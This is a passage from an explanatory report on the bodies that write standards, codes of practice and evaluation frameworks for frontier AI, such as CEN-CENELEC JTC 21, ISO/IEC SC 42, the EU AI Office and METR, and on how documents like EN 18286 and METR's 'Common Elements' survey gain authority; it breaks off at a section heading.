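# Who writes the standards and evaluation frameworks for frontier AI, and how they gain authority

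## The documents, and the bodies that write them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that build them work under a growing set of written rules about testing, security and risk. Parliaments have written only a small part of these rules. Most of the detail comes from standards committees, experts chosen by a regulator, the AI companies, small research organisations and government testing centres.

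Researchers often define frontier AI partly by its potential danger. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) follows Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who in 2023 described frontier systems as highly capable foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) that could have dangerous capabilities. This definition is hard to write into law because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it, so lawmakers use computing power instead. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) counts as having "systemic risk". This threshold is only a proxy for danger, so it can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists the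 extra duties for models classified this way, which are model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents, and adequate cybersecurity.

### Five kinds of document

People in the field use the word "standard" loosely. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses it for any detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough, such as a European code of practice or an industry association's best practices. He distinguishes this from a technical standard, which a standards organisation has codified, and notes that some technical standards have few readers.

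A **formal standard**, the second and narrower sort of text, is one that a recognised standards body adopts under its own voting rules. European standards bodies published the first one for the AI Act, EN 18286, in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it specifies how an organisation that provides AI systems should set up and maintain a quality management system, meaning its internal arrangements for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The standard gained legal weight on 14 October 2026, when the EU's Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records.

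EN 18286 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. It applies to frontier models only where a provider builds one into a high-risk system. General-purpose models have no formal European standard, and the Commission had not asked for one by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month. EN 18286 is also a process standard, which means it governs how an organisation works and contains no test that a model must pass. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that committees had mostly written terminology standards and were moving on to process standards, with much left to do on measurement and testing.

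A **code of practice** sets out one way to meet a legal duty, and companies choose whether to sign it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 takes the place of a missing standard for frontier models. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, which is a standard written at the Commission's request. But only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, which means that whoever follows the cited standard is taken to meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise.

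In a **company safety framework**, an AI developer lists the severe risks it tests for, sets thresholds for them, and says what it will do when a model reaches those thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example published in September 2023, requires stronger safeguards at higher levels of model capability. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, though California's SB 53 and other state laws now impose duties related to these documents.

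An **evaluation framework** is a set of tests with rules for running them and interpreting their results. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the AI Technology Evaluation. It grades models in selected areas using data exclusive to the programme. Exclusive data matter because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

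The final kind of document is a **law**, and the main example here is the AI Act. Elected institutions adopted it, and public authorities enforce it with fines. It already applies in part, and the last of its rules on high-risk systems take effect on 2 August 2028.

### Who drafts

Two committees do most of the formal standards work on AI. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the AI Act's harmonised standards. SC 42 is the worldwide committee, under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and first met in Beijing in April 2018. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the AI Act, appointed the Code of Practice's drafters. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that build frontier models. Two research organisations also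 test models. METR, in California, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete alone, and Apollo Research, in London, is best known for tests of deception. The government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and, at NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Drafting group | Who may join | Who holds the pen | How the group decides | What the public can learn about members |
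|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint; European associations and the Commission as observers | Project editors in the working groups | One vote per country in committee; national bodies vote on the text | Names of some office-holders; no list of experts' employers |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts whom national bodies nominate; liaison organisations | Project editors and working-group experts | National bodies vote, with a two-thirds threshold | Member countries, chair, liaison organisations |
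| Code of Practice | Eligible organisations and people who answered an open call | Chairs and vice-chairs whom the AI Office appointed | The chairs revise the text after each round of comments | Names of the chairs and vice-chairs |
| Single companies | Employees | Company staff | Company leadership approves | The company's name; individual drafters only sometimes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Firms that develop frontier models | The Forum, drawing on member firms and outside experts | Review before publication | Names of member firms |
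| METR, Apollo Research | Staff whom they hire | Their own researchers | Their own management; developers control access to unreleased models | Staff pages on their websites |
| CAISSI | Government staff; outside organisations can join a separate NIST consortium | Staff, with other agencies | Its director, within the Commerce Department | Names of leaders; little about the consortium's work |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Staff | Its leadership, within the UK technology ministry | Names of leaders |

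In the standards committees, individual experts draft the texts and countries vote on them. An engineer who wants to work on a JTC 21 text applies to their national "mirror" committee. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, tells Danes that anyone can join through its mirror committee. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) says the experts come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. Project editors do the writing, while convenors chair the working groups and seek agreement. Good editors appear to be scarce, since a slide in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* asks for "People who can write (!)". In October 2025, with the standards running late, the technical board above JTC 21 asked it to have small groups of already active experts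 finish the texts, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

Under CEN-CENELEC rules, each country sends one delegation to a joint committee, which decides by simple majority. European Commission officials attend but have no vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21, and that they explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. For texts the Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count, confined to one class of members. If the results differ, the second count prevails.

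SC 42 is much larger. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating national bodies, another 26 that observe, and more than 800 experts. By then the committee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way. Its texts pass through the stages that ISO lays down for all its standards:

1. National bodies vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must offer experts.
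2. A working group writes successive drafts. Its members sit as independent experts, not as national delegates.
3. The committee's national bodies comment and vote until they reach consensus.
4. Every ISO member may vote on the resulting draft, again over three months. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.
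5. A final yes-or-no ballot lasts two months, with the same thresholds.

ISO lists the countries and liaison organisations that belong to SC 42, but working documents require an account. JTC 21 discloses less about individuals. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even on the committee's internal platform, an expert's entry shows only the national body that appointed them, not their employer.

Independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, drafted the Code of Practice (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The process had no national delegations. The European Commission called for participants on 30 July 2024, sorted those who qualified into four working groups and planned three drafting rounds.

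Arrangements among companies are looser still. Each developer writes its own framework, and the Frontier Model Forum publishes papers on what such frameworks should contain. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists papers on the components of a framework (November 2024), thresholds (February 2025) and risk taxonomy (June 2025), among others. The Forum says this work relies heavily on the expertise of its member firms, along with outside experts.

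Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access, because only the developer has a model before its release. Government institutes test models too, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes a little far in describing safety claims about AI as resting entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. But CAISI relies on voluntary agreements to test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models, and says that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the underlying capability.

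CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a plan that NIST (2025) presented in June of that year, and took its present name in 2026. Its relevant duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and to work with NIST staff who help industry write voluntary standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller funding gap, almost sixfold, and notes that neither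 institute has direct regulatory powers.

NIST also runs a consortium of about 280 outside organisations. It admits new members with relevant technical capabilities on a first-come, first-served basis. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a consortium task group that writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for private standards bodies to take up. A text can therefore start in a government consortium and end up as a private body's standard. This process is difficult to follow from outside. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

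### Why legislators leave the detail to others

Since 1985, EU product laws under the New Approach have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act applies that method to software.

The usual argument for leaving particular tests and safeguards out of the law is speed. A law that named them would need amending each time the technology changed, and an amendment takes the Commission, Parliament and the member states' governments months or years. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the text sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the governments added one during the negotiations.

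This argument fits some kinds of document much better than others. The Code of Practice went from first draft to final text in about eight months. Standards committees can settle detail that a parliament cannot, but they are slow. EN 18286 arrived more than three years after the Commission requested it in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules. ISO committees typically revise a standard every five years.

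Expertise is the stronger reason. The Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the result anyway. Governments struggle to hire the same people. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted them to join the government for "tours of duty". The companies also have the unreleased models, so they are the first to learn what a new one can do.

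### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | The UK and US governments announce AI safety institutes |
| 12 July 2024 | The AI Act appears in the Official Journal |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI |
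| July 2025 | The Code of Practice appears in its final form |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act's rules start to apply, and enforcement begins |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 becomes the first harmonised standard in force under the AI Act |
| 25 November 2026 | The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration in the Commission's handling of AI standards, but suggests ways to make the process more transparent |

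## What makes a document an unavoidable citation

An **unavoidable citation** is a document that others in the field must cite, follow or explain departing from, whether or not the law requires it. For example, a provider of high-risk AI that doesn't follow EN 18286 has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on quality management. No rule requires researchers to cite a well-known survey of company safety frameworks, but one who leaves it out may have to explain why to a reviewer.

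A document is an unavoidable citation if leaving it out has consequences, which may be a fine, more paperwork or just a confused reader. A document that people can omit without consequence is merely popular. Whether a citation is unavoidable also depends on the person or organization. A text that every tester of bioweapon risks has to deal with may be irrelevant to a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications.

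### Three sources of authority

Legal force is the clearest reason a document becomes an unavoidable citation. When a law attaches consequences to a text, people follow the text even if they think it is badly written. A document can gain legal force on a single day, as EN 18286 did, and a legislature can take that force away.

People also defer to authors who know more than they do. A minister's adviser can't rerun a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, so relies on people who can. This trust weakens if the authors turn out to be wrong or to depend on someone with a stake in the result.

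People can cite a document because it is convenient, whether or not they think it is right. If twelve companies describe their safety plans under the same headings, a reader can compare them in an afternoon. The sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein describe standardisation as creating uniformity across time and space through agreed rules (*A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, 2010). Anyone who abandons the rules while others keep them loses the benefit of the agreement, so even a mediocre standard can last.

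The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private rule-makers such as ISO and the IEC in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). When one body becomes the obvious place to set rules on a subject, firms and countries compete over the text it writes. Büthe and Mattli found that the winners tend to be those who learn of proposals early and present a single position, and that their ability to do both depends on how well their national standards system fits the international one. Expertise and money help, in their account, but aren't enough.

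### How a text becomes hard to go around

*Some elements of a sociology of translation*, by the sociologist Michel Callon (1986), is a classic account of how somebody becomes indispensable. It follows three researchers who wanted to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They had seen Japanese growers raise scallops on submerged collectors, where the larvae attach and grow safe from predators, but nobody knew whether the French species would attach too. The researchers argued that fishermen who wanted a future catch and biologists who wanted knowledge both needed the answer, and that they needed the researchers' programme to get it. Callon calls such a position an obligatory passage point.

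Callon divides the process into four stages, which can overlap. The researchers define the problem so that others need them (problematisation). They weaken the others' ties to rivals (interessement) and settle who will play which part (enrolment). Finally, they speak for groups much larger than the few members they have dealt with (mobilisation). A few larvae on a collector stood for all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates stood for all the fishermen. Callon stresses that the process can fail, as it eventually did in St Brieuc.

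Documents can gain a similar position. When people read a survey instead of twelve long originals, they have less contact with the originals and begin to think about the field in terms of the survey's headings.

Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) helps explain why an early lead lasts. Merton used the term for the tendency of eminent scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and he connected this tendency to the concentration of resources and talent. Kalandadze, in *Matthew effect (in science)*, describes how a modest initial advantage grows into a substantial cumulative one.

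Suppose two surveys are equally good, but one has two citations and the other has one. If each new author picks between them in proportion to the citations they already have, the first survey has a two-in-three chance of getting the next citation. If it does, its chance of getting the one after that rises to three in four. A lead of a few weeks can become permanent this way. But a better survey would also pull ahead, so you can't tell from citation counts alone whether a survey was lucky or better.

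### The mechanism in five steps

These accounts suggest a sequence, and each step calls for its own evidence.

1. **An early text fills a gap.** People need an answer and have no accepted one. Good evidence would be documents from the time that ask for the answer, and the absence of a rival text of similar scope.
2. **Others borrow its terms.** Later texts should use its distinctive words or categories and credit it for them. Shared words alone prove little, since both texts may have taken them from a third.
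3. **Surveys and official reports cite it.** The citations are easy to find. The harder part is to check whether the citing sentence would lose its support without them.
4. **A law points to it.** The strongest evidence is the document's name in a law or an official notice. A law that takes over the idea without naming the document is weaker evidence.
5. **Departing from it costs more than following it.** Here one would look for companies that explain their departures, regulators who ask about them, or firms that drop a format they preferred. People who simply comply leave little trace, which makes this step the hardest to prove.

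The steps can come in another order, and a document can stop at any of them.

Gaps of the first kind still exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and the companies' Seoul commitments of 2024 all call for risk assessment but mostly leave the method open. The Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the phrase, and the paper finds no consensus on what it means. People will have a legal reason to read the first usable account of it.

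### A worked example: METR's "Common Elements"

METR, a Californian non-profit evaluator that runs on donations, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024. The document is mostly quotation. It lists eight features shared by the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and quotes the relevant passages under each. A reader who wants to know how much help with a biological weapon triggers stronger safeguards can read the three companies' answers one after another.

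In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks. METR then counted only three developers with detailed ones, and it presented the features these frameworks shared as an elaboration of the Seoul promises. Companies that still had to write a framework could use them as worked examples.

METR updated the document in November 2024 and expanded it in March 2025. The newer edition covers twelve companies, the original three plus Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. It has nine elements because METR split the conditions for halting work into one element for deployment and another for development. METR also renamed "covered threat models" as "capability thresholds".

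In this edition, METR asked whether the nine newer frameworks contained the components it had already found in the first three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three frameworks therefore supplied the checklist for all the others. METR does record departures, and notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains over purely catastrophic ones. But the checklist did not include features that only the newer frameworks shared.

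METR's December 2025 edition keeps the same companies and elements. The number of frameworks that contain each element changed a little:

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 | 11 | None |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
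| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
| Updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

At least one of the rising numbers probably reflects a change in METR's reading rather than companies conforming. The December edition still quotes what Cohere calls its first published version, so Cohere seems to have gained an element without revising its text.

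The larger change in December is that METR now follows the company excerpts with matching passages from the Code of Practice and SB 53. Under capability thresholds, for instance, it quotes the Code's requirement that companies define risk tiers by model capabilities, and SB 53's requirement that large developers describe their thresholds. A compliance officer can use the page to compare a draft framework with both texts. METR cautions in its first footnote that the document is "descriptive, not prescriptive" and that a gap between a company's framework and a legal text doesn't necessarily mean a breach. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, also disclaims any endorsement.

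A description of what companies do can still gain some authority. The Code, in a passage METR quotes, requires signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". A regulator who wanted to know what that means in practice could reasonably start with a survey of what twelve companies do.

The evidence for borrowed terms is mixed. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, credits METR for the term "frontier safety policies" and for part of its definition. But it also lists competing names, which have done better in official texts. The Code and SB 53 both use "framework". The structure spread instead, with its thresholds, tests and promised safeguards, and METR can claim some credit for that too. METR, which has been surveying the spread of the idea, says it introduced the concept in 2023, before Anthropic published the first example.

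"Common Elements" is a convenient reference by trusted authors, but the evidence here suggests that it is not an unavoidable citation. No law requires anyone to consult it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the Code requires its signatories to write one, so the legal obligations concern the type of document that METR surveys. Pistillo anticipated this in January 2025, when he noted that a draft of the Code already contained the core elements of these policies. There is also no sign that a company faces consequences for departing from METR's list. When Cohere and Nvidia did so, METR simply recorded the difference.

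### The International AI Safety Report as a channel

A citation in an official report can bring a small organisation's work to ministers who would never look for it. The most prominent such report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Singer and Munga (2026), who contributed to the report, write on its Carnegie Endowment page that governments called for the series at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and that this second edition appeared on 3 February 2026.

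Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Report and has final responsibility for it. The writing team under him has two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Its members come from universities, think tanks and research organisations, and include Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Nobody on the writing team lists METR or a frontier developer as an affiliation.

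Eighteen companies reviewed drafts, including eight of the twelve whose frameworks METR surveys. So did civil society organisations, senior advisers and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

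This arrangement gives the Report an unusual kind of authority. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords, but it doesn't speak for any government or make specific policy recommendations. Readers are likely to trust it because of who took part. Its scope also determines which other documents gain authority by being cited in it. The 2026 edition focuses on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. A leading survey of bias testing would therefore have been more likely to be cited in 2025 than in 2026.

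Bengio and colleagues cite the March 2025 edition of "Common Elements" three times, in a work with more than 1,400 references. The three citations do different jobs:

- In the section on risk management practices, METR supports the statement that company frameworks "share many similarities, but differ in key respects". A second survey, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, stands beside it, so the sentence would survive without METR.
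- In the section on technical safeguards, METR is the only source for the claim that developers' approaches to reducing risk vary widely. Here the Report relies on it, in a passage addressed to policymakers.
- In the section on societal resilience, METR appears next to the Code of Practice to show that evaluations have gained ground through voluntary commitments and policy. This is background to a different point, which is that methods for measuring capabilities and risks are still immature.

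METR's document is the only citation that supports a claim alone, and it doesn't quite fit that claim. It compiles what companies say they will do, while the Report's sentence also concerns which safeguards developers apply. The document shows that the written policies vary, but it can't show by itself how practice varies.

Elsewhere the Report does not rely on METR. Its table of frameworks covers the same twelve companies and cites their documents directly, in some cases in newer versions than METR's March edition used. For general statements about the frameworks, it relies more on the survey by Buhl and her co-authors, which it cites at least four times in the section on risk management. One of those co-authors, Ben Bucknall, is also a chapter lead of the Report. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, where the people who know a subject best have often written about it, but it makes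 the citations weaker evidence of how outsiders regard the survey.

The same overlap occurs with the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety. The Report cites an earlier edition at least five times in its chapter on risk management. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann are the lead writers of the newer edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, and Bengio sits on its steering committee. Casper also belongs to the Report's writing group, and Mindermann advised the Report's chair, so the two documents are not fully independent sources.

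### Does frequent citation produce authority?

The common argument has four premises:

1. Many later documents cite a text.
2. Those documents rely on it.
3. Regulators and companies treat the citations as a reason to adopt the text as their reference.
4. Once they have adopted it, departing from it costs more than following it.

If all four conditions hold, frequent citation has given the text authority. Testing the first means counting citations and, given the overlaps described above, checking who made them. Ten citations from one circle of authors are weaker evidence than three from people who have never met.

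The second premise often fails, because authors also cite out of habit or courtesy. Such ritual citations are hard to detect, and some citation formats make them harder to spot. Jackson and colleagues, for example, cite three references together for "accompanying literature" on thresholds and best practices. All three may be relevant, but a reader can't tell which of them supports what. The International AI Safety Report cites METR once as the only support for a claim and once alongside other sources, and mentions it once.

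The third premise may not hold for regulators. Many companies use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but the European Commission rejected it as a basis for compliance with the AI Act. The standard's popularity didn't help because the Commission could judge the text against its own legal requirements. Citations probably matter more to officials who have little time and no such requirements to apply, as is the case in much of frontier AI policy.

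The fourth premise is most secure where a law makes it hard to depart from the text. Without such a law, the difficulty depends on how much others have built on the text. A company can easily reorder METR's nine headings, but it would find it much harder to abandon risk thresholds that its tests, security plans and reports to regulators all depend on.

When a text has both citations and authority, the citations may have come second. METR added the Code and SB 53 to its survey after they had become official, and the International AI Safety Report discusses both for much the same reason. If most citations to a text come after a law adopts it, they are poor evidence of how it gained authority. A text can also have authority without being cited. The White House's framework for testing frontier models may be an example, since the government has not published it and outsiders cannot quote it.

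## European standards committees and the presumption of conformity

The European Union has a formal procedure for giving a privately written standard legal force. The procedure ends when the European Commission publishes the standard's title and number in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the presumption of conformity begins. The Journal does not publish the text of the standard, which national standards bodies sell.

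A company that ignores the standard must interpret the AI Act's broad terms itself. Article 9, for instance, requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify how much risk that is. According to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance in-house. A harmonised standard gives them the criteria for that assessment.

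### From request to citation

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards in support of a law. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had its final text, and issued an amended request in 2025.
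2. **Drafting.** Working groups in JTC 21 write the text. CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission every six months, and have to say how they have involved small firms and groups that represent society.
3. **Public enquiry and vote.** The national standards bodies open the draft to comments from anyone with an interest. They then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the result.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the standard against the Act and against its own request.
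5. **Citation.** If the standard passes, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the reference in the Official Journal.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object that it falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Officials assess standards against a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For example, the wording of a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. In other fields the Commission has paid outside consultants, including EY, to do this work. EY has people on JTC 21, and the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the firm would not assess the AI standards. The AI Office and the Commission's own research centre will assess them instead.

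The Commission also influences the drafts long before they reach this stage. It left ETSI, the telecommunications body, out of the request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft JTC 21 had under way. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The experts therefore learned what the Commission would reject while they could still change the drafts.

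The Commission says it cannot interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. If a finished standard is deficient, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and Article 41 of the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

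### What the courts decided

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a European standard that a private body had written. The standard covered crushed rock. An Irish builder had sued its supplier over rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell and crack a floor, after a building in Dublin was damaged.

The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference. It relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, closely monitoring the work and deciding whether to publish the reference. The Court considered that the standard still had legal effects even though suppliers may prove compliance by other means.

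The ruling gave standards a higher legal status and made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for them. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce. The Ombudsman later asked how this was consistent with *James Elliott*. The Commission answered that the quotation was incomplete, since the same letter had mentioned the Commission's power to endorse or refuse standards. It accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and assess the result.

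In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in consumer products. The Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law overrode the grounds for refusal. The Commission now accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law.

The Commission and the European Ombudsman disagree about access to documents produced before a standard is cited. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effects, so the ruling covers neither the draft nor the minutes of the meetings that produced it. It adds that it must refuse disclosure because releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took a more open view in a letter of April 2026, noting that the Court had taken no position on agendas,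 minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). It is therefore unsettled whether citizens, who can insist on reading a cited standard, also have a right to learn who wrote it.

### High-risk systems, and no request for general-purpose models

The standards now being developed are for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's request covers matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The request's explanation of the presumption of conformity refers only to high-risk systems (European Commission).

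Article 40 of the AI Act also extends the presumption to general-purpose models whose providers follow a cited standard, and it lets the Commission request standards for these models. But the Commission had made no such request by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service.

JTC 21's work therefore affects frontier developers only indirectly for now. A hospital supplier that builds a triage tool on a frontier model may have to meet the high-risk rules, and will probably ask the model's developer for information to help it comply. If the Commission later requests standards for the models themselves, the drafting would follow the same procedure, perhaps with many of the same people.

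The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### Why the Commission cited EN 18286 and rejected ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. The candidate standards for showing compliance were ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed, and EN 18286, which JTC 21 had to write.

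CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, and the Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, a provider that implements the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* mentions that the standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but the presumption does not extend to the Act's separate requirements on those subjects. A provider with every procedure in EN 18286 in place must still prove that its product is accurate and secure.

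In rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, the European Commission cited the standard's concept of "risk" and the overall objective of the management system it describes. The Commission reads "risk" in the standard as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and discovers that the software marks down people over fifty. A manager concerned with organisational risk would ask what this could cost the company in lawsuits and lost customers, and might decide that a repair would cost more. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them ever finds out. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, so a company that follows it would consider the harm to applicants. But the standard lets the company weigh that harm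 against its own objectives, and a law on fundamental rights can't leave that decision to the company.

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both govern an organisation's processes, but they differ in objective. The processes in EN 18286 are meant to make sure that each high-risk system meets the AI Act. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes while the Act deals with products. This can't be the whole explanation, because EN 18286 also deals with processes.

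Members of JTC 21 argued over which of the two texts to choose. An expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the international committee, SC 42, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies and the United States had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee who had edited that standard in SC 42 also became JTC 21's editor for quality management. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and departing from the rest. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered only their impressions.

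This case is evidence that the largest companies don't always get what they want from European standards. They had a finished text, many users and a well-placed editor, and the Commission still rejected it. It could do so because the ISO text clearly doesn't match the Act's definition of risk. Where the Act is vaguer, an international text would be harder to reject.

More than a third of the standards JTC 21 had under development in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, according to its published work plan. The plan lists editors for seven of those international texts, and six of the seven represented companies. The Commission has said that CEN and CENELEC may adopt international standards that fit the Act, and that European experts were heavily involved in writing some of them. An expert who missed the drafting in SC 42 may therefore find much of the text already settled when it reaches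 JTC 21.

### Two counts of JTC 21's members

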